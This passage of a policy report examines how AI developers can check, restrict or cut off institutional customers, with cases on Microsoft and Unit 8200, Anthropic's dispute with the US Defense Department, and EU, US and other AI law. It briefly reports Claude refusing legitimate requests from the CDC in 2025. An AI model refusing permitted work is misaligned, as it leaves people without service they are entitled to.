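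The checks could also end up testing only an institution's paperwork. AML RightSource, a financial crime compliance company, warns that a bank's controls may look good "on paper" while their effectiveness is hard to assess. Ministries would soon learn which answers developers like, and consultants would sell ministries ready-made policies. An institution can also ignore a sound assessment, as Kenya's health insurance authority did.

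Evidence that is hard to fake offers some protection. The developer could choose the 300 test letters at random from the ministry's archive, with names removed, instead of accepting the ministry's selection. It could test the nurses with planted errors during a trial week, as Nevada could test its referees. It could also ask to see the system switched off for a day. A determined ministry could still stage a good trial week, and a nurse named on the form in March may have left by June, so the developer would have to repeat the checks after granting access.

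## What can a developer do when an institution refuses limits or breaks them?

If a repeat check finds that the health ministry's four nurses now spend eight seconds on each referral letter, the developer can ask for an explanation, add conditions, restrict what the model does, suspend access or end the contract. Each step works only if the ministry would lose something by ignoring it. A powerful customer may have little to lose, as Microsoft found with Israeli military intelligence and Anthropic with the US Defense Department.

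### From a question to a closed account

Asking the institution about a breach may be enough to fix it, because some breaches are accidental. The ministry might not know that its integrator has redesigned the screen so that nurses no longer see the original letter. A contract can oblige the customer to answer, as Anthropic's terms on Amazon's cloud do, but it helps if the developer already has a specific fact to ask about. The ministry will say yes if asked whether nurses review the letters, but it will have to explain more if asked how they got through 1,200 letters in 40 minutes.

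A developer has the most power to set conditions before a contract is signed or renewed, because the customer still needs its signature. Nevada's accuracy target could delay the launch because it was in the contract. During a contract, the customer can refuse new conditions unless the developer has reserved the right to change its terms. A small office probably accepted such a clause without discussion, while a national government may have had it removed.

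A developer that controls the running model can restrict features without the customer's agreement. It could block recommendations to stop a benefit, for example, and leave translation on. OpenAI stresses this kind of control in its agreement with the Defense Department, under which it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems and supplies the model only through the cloud. Restrictions can also affect users they weren't meant for. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly in court.

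Whether a developer can suspend a single institution's access depends on who controls the account. A developer that sells through a cloud host may have to persuade the host to act. If an integrator serves 50 benefits offices through one account, suspending that account to stop one office cuts off the other 49. Because a suspension can be reversed, a customer that knows exactly what would restore its access has a reason to comply.

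Ending the contract is most useful as a threat. Once the contract ends, the developer loses its right to question the customer and its ability to restrict features, and the customer may carry on as before with another company's model.

### Unit 8200 and Microsoft's cloud

The commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021. According to an investigation by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, from 2022 the unit used Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources quoted in Berger (2025), *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, said the unit did this because its own computers could not "bear the weight of an entire population's phone calls".

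The system reportedly recorded millions of calls a day. Sources told the journalists that officers used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit intended to store.

Microsoft's first review missed all this. In May 2025, after AP had reported on the Israeli army's growing use of its products, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people. It had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, with help from an outside firm. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own machines or on other companies' clouds. Those limits do not explain why it found no evidence, because the recordings were reportedly on Microsoft's own servers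 in the Netherlands.

The Guardian published its investigation on 6 August 2025. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it won't read their content in this kind of inquiry.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of" the reporting, including evidence about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

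The review ended in June 2026 with the same factual findings. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. Microsoft is now changing how it reviews national security contracts before signing them, and it has opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

Microsoft is also reconsidering how it manages staff who hold security clearances in certain foreign countries. That may be the most important change, because an employee with a clearance could know what a customer is doing and be legally barred from telling head office. A month before the review ended, the head of Microsoft Israel left. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft had investigated whether the subsidiary was open with headquarters about the ministry's use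 of its systems. Microsoft's summary doesn't mention the departure. In May, EFF and other rights groups had asked Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses.

### Did the cut-off change anything?

An Israeli security official told AP that Microsoft's reduction of the army's access did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. The official was anonymous and had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but other evidence also suggests that the army lost little. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report reprinted by the Irish Examiner, put the store of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes. Sources said that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of The Guardian's first article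 and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to The Guardian's questions.

Microsoft took 50 days to act after the article appeared. Copying 8,000 terabytes takes about a week over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. An immediate freeze might have stopped the transfer, but Microsoft would have been acting on allegations it had not checked.

The cut-off was also narrow. The Israeli army had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell AP how it would prevent the same work from moving to one of them. Hossam Nasr, one of the employees Microsoft had fired after protests, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but complained that most of the contract remained intact.

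Since then the Israeli military has moved a large part of its cloud work to Amazon and Google, Globes reports, and the ministry wants a smaller contract with Microsoft from the end of 2026. The move may have taken time and money. But Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres in Israel specifically to keep government data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. If the recordings are now there, outsiders have even less influence over their use. Microsoft stopped supplying some services, but nobody has publicly shown that the surveillance stopped or shrank.

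Berger still sees value in companies acting as a check, because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to the executive on national security. According to the same article, security agencies may avoid private suppliers altogether if companies often cut them off.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was over whether a company can hold a powerful state to limits that the state rejects. The department does not lack capacity. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the company a top secret clearance, and it has to defend its decisions in court.

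The department had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered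 to help the department switch to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on the government or sabotage its systems. Or the department might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

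Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Even so, the department required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department relied on two procurement laws. On 27 August Judge Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and broken one of those laws. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could secretly interfere with models in use. Officials were also discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

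In April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the second law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military supply during a conflict. The court upheld the designation on 25 September, with Judge Henderson dissenting, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

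Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. As of December 2026, one court has upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's systems and another has ruled against the wider ban on dealing with Anthropic. Neither court required the department to accept Anthropic's limits, and Judge Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

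Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A commander has good reason to want a system that will not stop working during an operation. But Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce its limits technically, so it could not have interrupted an operation. For the same reason, the limits would have done little to protect anyone if the department had decided to ignore them.

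OpenAI agreed to allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes" but kept similar limits. It may be better able to enforce them because it has more technical control than Anthropic had. But outsiders will find it harder to judge how much those limits restrict, since a dispute could depend on whether a surveillance programme counts as lawful.

In January 2026 Hegseth had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Defense Department contract for AI services. In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, drafted a similar clause. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), it would have given the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" purpose and barred an AI system from refusing work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".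 Read literally, the clause could have covered Anthropic's requirement that a qualified person review benefits decisions.

The GSA revised its proposed AI contract clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version pulls back from the sweeping licence and gives suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government ends a contract for cause. The GSA does not appear to have issued a final version.

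### When the customer can go elsewhere

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Smaller institutions have alternatives too, including open-weight models they can run themselves. These may be less capable than the best closed models, but some institutions don't need that much capability.

A somewhat weaker model would be a problem for a team looking for software flaws, but hardly for an office that drafts benefit letters. The gap may be larger in a less common language than general benchmarks show, so the ministry that sorts referral letters would need to run its tests again.

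When an institution uses a model for ordinary administrative work, the model's quality gives the developer only modest leverage. The difficulty of switching gives it more, because an office may need new servers, another integrator, new tests and staff training. A small clinic may depend on a single product, but a large government can pay for these changes or keep several suppliers under contract. Developers therefore have the least leverage over the institutions with the most power to harm people.

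A developer should also compare cutting off an institution with what it could achieve by staying. Suppose an office wrongly stops 200 benefits a month because its clerks approve the model's drafts without reading them. If the developer leaves, and the office takes a month to install a rival's model and then carries on as before, leaving prevents at most 200 wrongful suspensions. If the developer stays and its conditions prevent a quarter of the wrongful suspensions, it prevents 50 a month and reaches the same total after four months. But if the office signs the conditions and ignores them, staying prevents nothing, and the developer's model keeps producing the drafts.

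Refusal achieves more when rivals have the same rule, because the institution then has to run an open-weight model or go without. If one large developer will accept almost any customer, the others' refusals mostly send the business to that developer. Common limits have some support within the industry. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case.

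An open-weight replacement may also leave affected people worse off, because no developer can correct its faults centrally or ask about a sudden rise in suspensions.

### Who is hurt when access ends?

The Defense Department gave its own officials up to 180 days to remove Claude. A developer that suspended a county benefits office overnight would give it far less time to adjust, even though the office has fewer engineers and may have no other supplier lined up.

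How much harm a cut-off does depends mainly on what the model was doing.

| What the model does | What happens if it stops tomorrow |
|---|---|
| Recommends which benefits to suspend | Payments continue unless staff stop them |
| Drafts decisions on new claims | Applicants wait |
| Checks a clinician's notes | The consultation goes ahead without a second opinion |
| Follows up patients who stop treatment | Nobody contacts them unless staff take over |
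| Drafts police requests to freeze accounts | Officers write their own, so fraud victims may lose money in the delay |

A developer can switch off the first of these quickly. The office may overpay some people, but nobody goes without food because the software has stopped. Switching off the model for new claims, however, creates a backlog. If an office decides 1,000 claims a day with the model and 400 without it, 12,000 people will be waiting after 20 working days. A developer worried about wrongful refusals could instead block only the drafts that refuse a claim. The office could then keep approving straightforward claims quickly while its staff decided the rest by hand.

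In health care, how safely a developer can withdraw its model depends largely on whether the institution has kept its staff. Penda's clinicians treated thousands of trial patients without AI Consult, and there was no clear difference in outcomes between them and the patients treated with it, so the clinics could probably lose the tool for a month without a disaster. El Salvador plans to have software order tests for people with diabetes and follow up with them. If Google withdrew Gemini suddenly, some of those patients might miss tests, and the country has dismissed many of the health workers who could have called them.

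These risks are a reason to plan an exit before the contract starts. The institution could keep enough trained staff to do the work by hand and have them rehearse it, and the developer could state how much notice it will give. The institution would also need to keep the model's past drafts, because a claimant may appeal months after the model is withdrawn. However, a long notice period could give an institution time to go on causing the harm, and Unit 8200 needed only a few days to move its recordings.

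An institution can also use its dependence on a model to resist suspension. A health ministry that has dismissed its clerks can truthfully tell the developer that any suspension will hurt the public. The developer then has to weigh the patients who need the service against those it is harming. If the developer gives way every time, other ministries will learn that becoming dependent is the best protection against being cut off.

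### Can better oversight replace refusal?

OpenAI is trying to strengthen the bodies that supervise its government customers. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, published on 18 August 2026, the company promised oversight bodies in democratic governments $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products over the following year. It will also help them test software for examining the records behind an AI-assisted decision, including what officials gave the model, what it produced and which other tools it used.

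The oversight bodies will keep control of the evidence and findings. The software will work with other companies' models where feasible, which matters because a watchdog that could examine only OpenAI's models would miss much of what a government does.

The sum is small. Divided among 20 oversight bodies, $5 million comes to $250,000 each, roughly enough to employ one or two specialists for a year, and part of it is in credits. The Defense Department's agreement with Anthropic alone was worth up to 40 times the whole programme. A watchdog that OpenAI has trained and equipped may also hesitate to criticise it, even if OpenAI never asks for anything in return.

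Still, the idea suits an oversight body that has legal powers but lacks expertise. A legislative committee in Nevada can call officials to explain the unemployment tool, and better software might help its staff find appeals where referees signed a wrong draft. OpenAI's programme is for national security, so the committee probably doesn't qualify, but a developer could easily offer welfare auditors the same help.

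Training achieves much less where the watchdog has no power to demand records or act on them. Kenya's ombudsman made the health insurance authority disclose its formula, but the authority still withheld the weights. With more technical skill, the ombudsman would have known exactly what was missing but would still not have obtained it. Where a minister can dismiss the inspector, there may be no independent body to train.

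Even a promising watchdog takes time to become effective, and the institution may make thousands of decisions a month in the meantime. A developer could start with uses that don't decide anyone's case and add others once the watchdog has the records, staff and authority to check them. It would have to be willing to refuse the additional uses if the watchdog never got all three.

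## What does the law require of developers and of institutions?

A ministry that ignores a developer's conditions may still have legal duties. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rules, with separate duties for the developer of a model, the company that builds a system on it and the institution that uses the system. But most of the duties that would protect a benefit claimant do not apply until December 2027 or later.

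### How the EU divides the duties

Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. This includes a model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and the kinds of data used to train it. The requirement should help sellers like those who told Kuehnert and colleagues that developers had never given them such information. The information would help with the two-month payslip only if the developer had found that fault and thought it worth mentioning. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk".

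The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. A voluntary code of practice lists risks including major accidents, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). These risks are different in kind from errors such as misreading a payslip.

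The rules on high-risk systems come much closer to it. They cover systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. They also cover emergency triage and several police uses, such as profiling people during an investigation. A tool that drafts benefit suspensions would almost certainly count as high-risk. The Act exempts some narrow and preparatory tasks, so the tool's maker might argue that it only prepares the clerk's decision. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and assessing someone's finances from their file may well count as profiling.

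The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, write instructions for its users, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The maker must also keep monitoring the system after selling it, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The institution must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and tell affected people that it is using the system. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The institution would therefore still have a record if a claimant took three months to discover a mistake, whereas OpenAI normally deletes requests after 30 days.

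Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. They must describe who will be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and how people can complain, then send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products. They do not need the authority's approval to start using the system. The AI Office will supply a questionnaire to simplify the assessment. This should help institutions without specialists, but it may also encourage staff to fill it in without testing anything.

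### When an integrator becomes responsible

A company that builds a benefits system on someone else's model and sells it under its own name is the system's "provider" in EU law and has the maker's duties. A company or institution can also acquire those duties if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A welfare office that told staff to use a general chatbot to decide claims could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system and take on engineering duties, even if it employs no engineers.

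The company that made the original system must then help the new provider. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, that help includes technical documentation, "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing. But the original maker need not provide any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It is reasonable not to make a company support a use it has forbidden, but the exception also gives a company that knows its system's faults a reason to forbid such uses on paper and say nothing more to those who go ahead.

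A separate rule requires the maker of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or other component for it to agree in writing on the information, access and help the maker needs to comply. This rule has no similar opt-out, and it applies even to general-purpose models with an open-source licence. It is unclear how a developer could reach a written agreement with a company that only downloaded its model. The 2026 amendment made breaches of both rules punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine gives a small maker a better chance of getting answers from a large developer than its contract alone would.

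Public institutions may face no such penalty, because each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. The AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise the welfare office. To examine what the welfare office has been doing, a national equality body can ask those authorities for records about a system, which they must obtain from its maker or the institution if necessary.

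### What applies when

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The delay covers law enforcement as well as public benefits (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| Who | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | Inform companies that build on the model; if it poses systemic risk, test it and report incidents | August 2025 |
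| Makers and users of systems for benefits, policing and emergency triage | High-risk duties, including rights assessments by public bodies | 2 December 2027 |
| Makers and users of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | High-risk duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Makers and users of public authorities' older high-risk systems | High-risk duties, even if the design has not changed | 2 August 2030 |

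The last date creates a large gap. An integrator that sells a casework product to one welfare office in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to other offices after December, and none of the offices has to meet the high-risk rules until August 2030 unless the design changes significantly. The law does not settle whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one is a significant change. If it is, the integrator has a reason to keep an old model that makes more mistakes.

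There were reasons to wait, since a developer cannot easily show that it meets an unfinished standard, and an institution might have spent its small budget on lawyers. But those reasons do not help a claimant who loses a benefit in 2028.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality. Microsoft's code of conduct contains a very similar ban. Institutions must also help their staff understand AI, although the 2026 amendment clarified that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The European Union now allows institutions, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to check systems for bias, but does not require it.

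### Can the affected person sue?

Fines do not compensate the claimant, but new EU product liability rules, in Directive 2024/2853, may entitle them to compensation in some cases. The rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and they treat software as a product whether customers download it or use it online. The claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that looks likely.

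An injured person can sue both the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component. A model built into a casework product is arguably a component, so the developer of a defective model could be liable alongside the product's maker. The rules exclude free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

The kind of harm matters more than the choice of defendant. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination on its own. A patient whose health suffers because a clinical tool suggested the wrong dose could have a claim. Someone who loses three months' benefits could not sue under these rules for the missing money. They might have a claim if losing the benefit made them ill, but they would have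 to show that a defect in the software led to the illness, even though a clerk's decision and perhaps an unpaid heating bill came in between. A shopkeeper whose bank account the police froze by mistake would be in much the same position.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion directive that would have made fault easier to prove in other claims about AI, including discrimination claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. For most claimants the main remedy is still to appeal the office's decision under national law. An appeal can restore the payment, but the developer may never hear about it.

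### American laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The harm must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make weapons, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

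A wrongly stopped benefit falls far below this threshold. A disaster like Michigan's would not have counted either, even if a frontier model had caused it. The 20,500 wrongful fraud findings that the state's auditor identified would have had to cost people almost $49,000 each to reach $1 billion, and they built up case by case over about two years. Administrative harm usually consists of related incidents that are too small to report individually, and Schwab and colleagues cite research by Gomez and others that found no mechanism in the law for adding such incidents together.

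New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect in January 2027. New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Neither requirement would cover a case in which an institution wrongly stops someone's benefits.

Legislators can reasonably answer that welfare law and appeals tribunals already deal with benefits, and that a state emergency agency doesn't need a report every time a model misreads a payslip. American laws that do cover individual cases, such as those on AI-written police reports, tend to put the duty on the institution. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The maker of a benefits system might therefore have to report that the system was discriminating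 against disabled claimants, even if nobody was physically hurt.

### Where duties fall in other countries

Most governments have no frontier developer on their territory to regulate. Schwab and colleagues studied 101 laws, codes, strategies and bills from twenty such jurisdictions, including India, Kenya, Brazil, Japan and the EU. They looked for provisions on assessing serious risks, testing AI, prohibiting certain uses and reporting serious incidents. By 30 July 2026 they had found 382 provisions, of which 85 (22 per cent) were binding. The EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions had none.

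Where duties exist, they fall mostly on organisations that use, buy or distribute AI, because regulators already had power over them. A financial supervisor, for example, can press a bank to test a chatbot because the bank needs its licence, but it has no such hold over the company that trained the model. Of the 136 provisions on testing, only six are binding, and two of those reach the company that built the model. One is in the EU and the other in South Korea. (The study's summary mentions only the EU, which seems to be a slip.)

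The results of these checks often stay within the organisation that ran them. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the findings to a named authority, and 65 per cent expressly do not. In 90 of the 136 testing provisions, organisations can or must test their own systems. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that can evaluate AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Among the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU gives developers a binding duty to report serious incidents.

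No jurisdiction in the study has a body responsible for combining reports from different companies and institutions. If ten benefits offices in three countries each found that the same model misread two-month payslips, no public authority would be responsible for noticing the shared fault. The developer might be the only organisation able to notice it, provided the offices reported it to the developer.

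Kenya, where Penda's clinicians use GPT-4o, has a national strategy and a bill that would place demanding duties on developers, but no binding provisions of the kind the study counted. India has one binding instrument, which concerns online intermediaries and would not govern how detectives in Maharashtra use their investigation copilot. India's guidelines also propose an unusual national database to which organisations could report incidents without fear of a penalty. The state might learn of far more mistakes this way, though it would give up some of its power to punish them.

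Governments can also make rules for themselves without waiting for a general AI law. Brazil's National Council of Justice requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours and can order them to correct the problem. Japan's procurement guideline calls for tests before a public body starts using a generative AI system and again after a major update to the model. Retesting would protect a welfare office whose supplier changed the model after the first test, but only if someone at the office knew how to judge the results.

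These counts cover what documents require, which may differ from what people do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that organisations there take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so some of the 78 per cent that is not binding may be followed in practice. The study also leaves out general laws that were not written with general-purpose AI in mind. A Kenyan patient or an Indian suspect may have a good claim under constitutional or administrative law, but they would need to know that a model was involved and find a court willing to hear the case.

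### Do EU duties protect people elsewhere?

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. It also applies to foreign companies and institutions if people use their system's output in the EU. Because the Act regulates business in Europe, it gives no rights to a suspect in Nagpur or a patient in Nairobi. A European company could sell a benefits system to a ministry on another continent without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it did not sell the system in the EU and nobody used the output there. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply worldwide, but they are not binding law.

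People outside the EU might benefit if companies find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Christoph, in work summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that a developer can sell the same model worldwide and supply full documentation only to European customers, because preparing a second, thinner set of documents costs little. Data protection law was different because companies had to rebuild the systems that handled people's data. But Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice change the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would be too expensive.

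Both arguments could be right, because they concern different duties. If the EU's rules lead a developer to train a model to refuse help with weapons, people in every country get the safer model. But the duties that would help a benefit claimant mostly concern the finished system and the institution using it, so training a reviewer in Vienna or notifying claimants in Lisbon does not help a claimant in Lagos. The developer's notes about its model's weaknesses are an intermediate case. Once the developer has written them for European integrators, sending them to a Nigerian one would take almost no effort, but the Act does not require this.

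### How a weak rule can lower safety

Many countries have no power over a model's developer, so they have little choice but to regulate the companies and institutions that use the model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a simple game to show that such regulation could make the product less safe under some conditions.

The game has two firms, a developer and an integrator. The developer first chooses how safe to make its model. The integrator then adapts the model and can make it safer, but not less safe. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue. Each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both. If either firm decides not to take part, neither earns anything.

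Suppose the revenue equals the final level of safety, *s*, and the firms split it evenly. The developer achieves safety *d*, at a cost of *d*², and the integrator adds the rest, at a cost of (*s* − *d*)². Their profits are:

Developer: ½*s* − *d*²

Integrator: ½*s* − (*s* − *d*)²

Without regulation, each firm adds safety until one more unit would cost as much as the ½ that unit earns the firm. Each firm therefore contributes 0.25, which gives the product a total safety level of 0.50 and each firm a profit of 0.1875.

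Now the regulator requires the integrator's finished product to reach 0.49. The developer can do nothing, because it knows the integrator will have to make up the difference. The integrator spends 0.2401 to earn 0.245, so it makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer also receives 0.245 and has no costs, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

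The other rows below use the same assumptions.

| Safety floor | Developer adds | Integrator adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 for the integrator | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 for the integrator | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 for the integrator | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the integrator | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the firms split revenue evenly, any safety floor for the integrator between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor will lower safety however the firms divide the revenue, provided each gets a share. A floor at or above the level the firms would have reached anyway never lowers safety.

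In the paper's own version of the example, the firms renegotiate the revenue split once they know the safety floor is 0.49. The developer's effort falls only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.245, but its share of the revenue rises to about 88 per cent and the integrator's profit drops to zero. Final safety is again 0.49. In this version, the rule does little harm to safety and mainly moves money from the integrator to the developer.

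When both firms face a floor, as in the table's last row, each earns 0.25, more than with no rules. They could not rely on a private promise to achieve this, because once the developer had done its half, the integrator would make more money by adding only 0.25. The regulation works because it holds each firm to its part, which may help explain why some companies ask for it.

The EU has floors of both kinds, but they cover different dangers. Its safety duties for developers concern systemic risks, while the maker of a benefits system must make it accurate. If the system misreads a payslip, the developer's main duties are to provide information and help. In the game, the developer contributes nothing when the floor is 0.49. EU law requires more than that, but less than a duty to fix the fault.

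The game's assumptions limit how far it applies to low-oversight institutions. It treats safety as a single number, assumes that the regulator enforces every floor, and leaves out the institution that uses the product. It is also not tested on real companies. Most importantly, the result holds only if customers already pay for more safety than the law requires. A welfare office that cannot tell a good accuracy figure from a bad one is unlikely to pay extra for a better one. In such a market, firms may be providing so little safety that even a modest floor would help if someone enforced it.

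The developer in the game also gets all its revenue from this one integrator. When the floor is 0.60, the developer adds 0.05 only because the integrator would otherwise lose money and leave. OpenAI or Google would have much less reason to do the same for an integrator in a small, poor country. A strict rule there might drive the integrator out and leave clinics without the tool, while the developer kept selling the same model elsewhere.

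## On what grounds could a developer be responsible for a customer's decisions?

Someone who cannot sue a developer may still have a moral claim against it. An invented case illustrates what that claim could rest on. A poor country's pension agency reviews 10,000 disability pensions a year, using a tool that a local integrator built on a developer's model. The model reads each claimant's medical letter and recommends whether to keep paying. Doctors in this country write "stable" about conditions that will never improve, such as a paralysed leg, but the model often treats the word as a sign of recovery. Officials approve most recommendations in under a minute, and 300 people a year wrongly lose a pension worth $600 a year. Nobody at the agency can test the tool, and the agency's director appoints the panel that hears appeals.

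The developer's share of responsibility depends partly on what it knew and did. It may have sold access on standard terms without hearing of the agency. It may have learned of the misreading from another customer six months ago and warned nobody. Or its engineers may have helped the integrator write the model's instructions and design the officials' screen.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* in June 2011. The principles set out what states and companies owe to people whose rights a business may harm. They are not legally binding, but they directly address harm done by a company's customers.

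States have the primary duty to take steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuses by companies on their territory, and they must give victims access to a remedy. A state keeps its human rights obligations when it hires a company to provide a public service. The pension agency is part of the state, so it should be protecting the pensioners whose money it is stopping.

A company has a responsibility to respect human rights wherever it operates. This responsibility exists "independently of States' abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations, so a weak ministry does not excuse a developer. It covers all internationally recognised rights, including the right to social security. The company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for ways its business could harm people, acting on what it finds, checking the results and reporting on them. Its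 further responsibilities depend on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it, or is only "directly linked" to it through its products.

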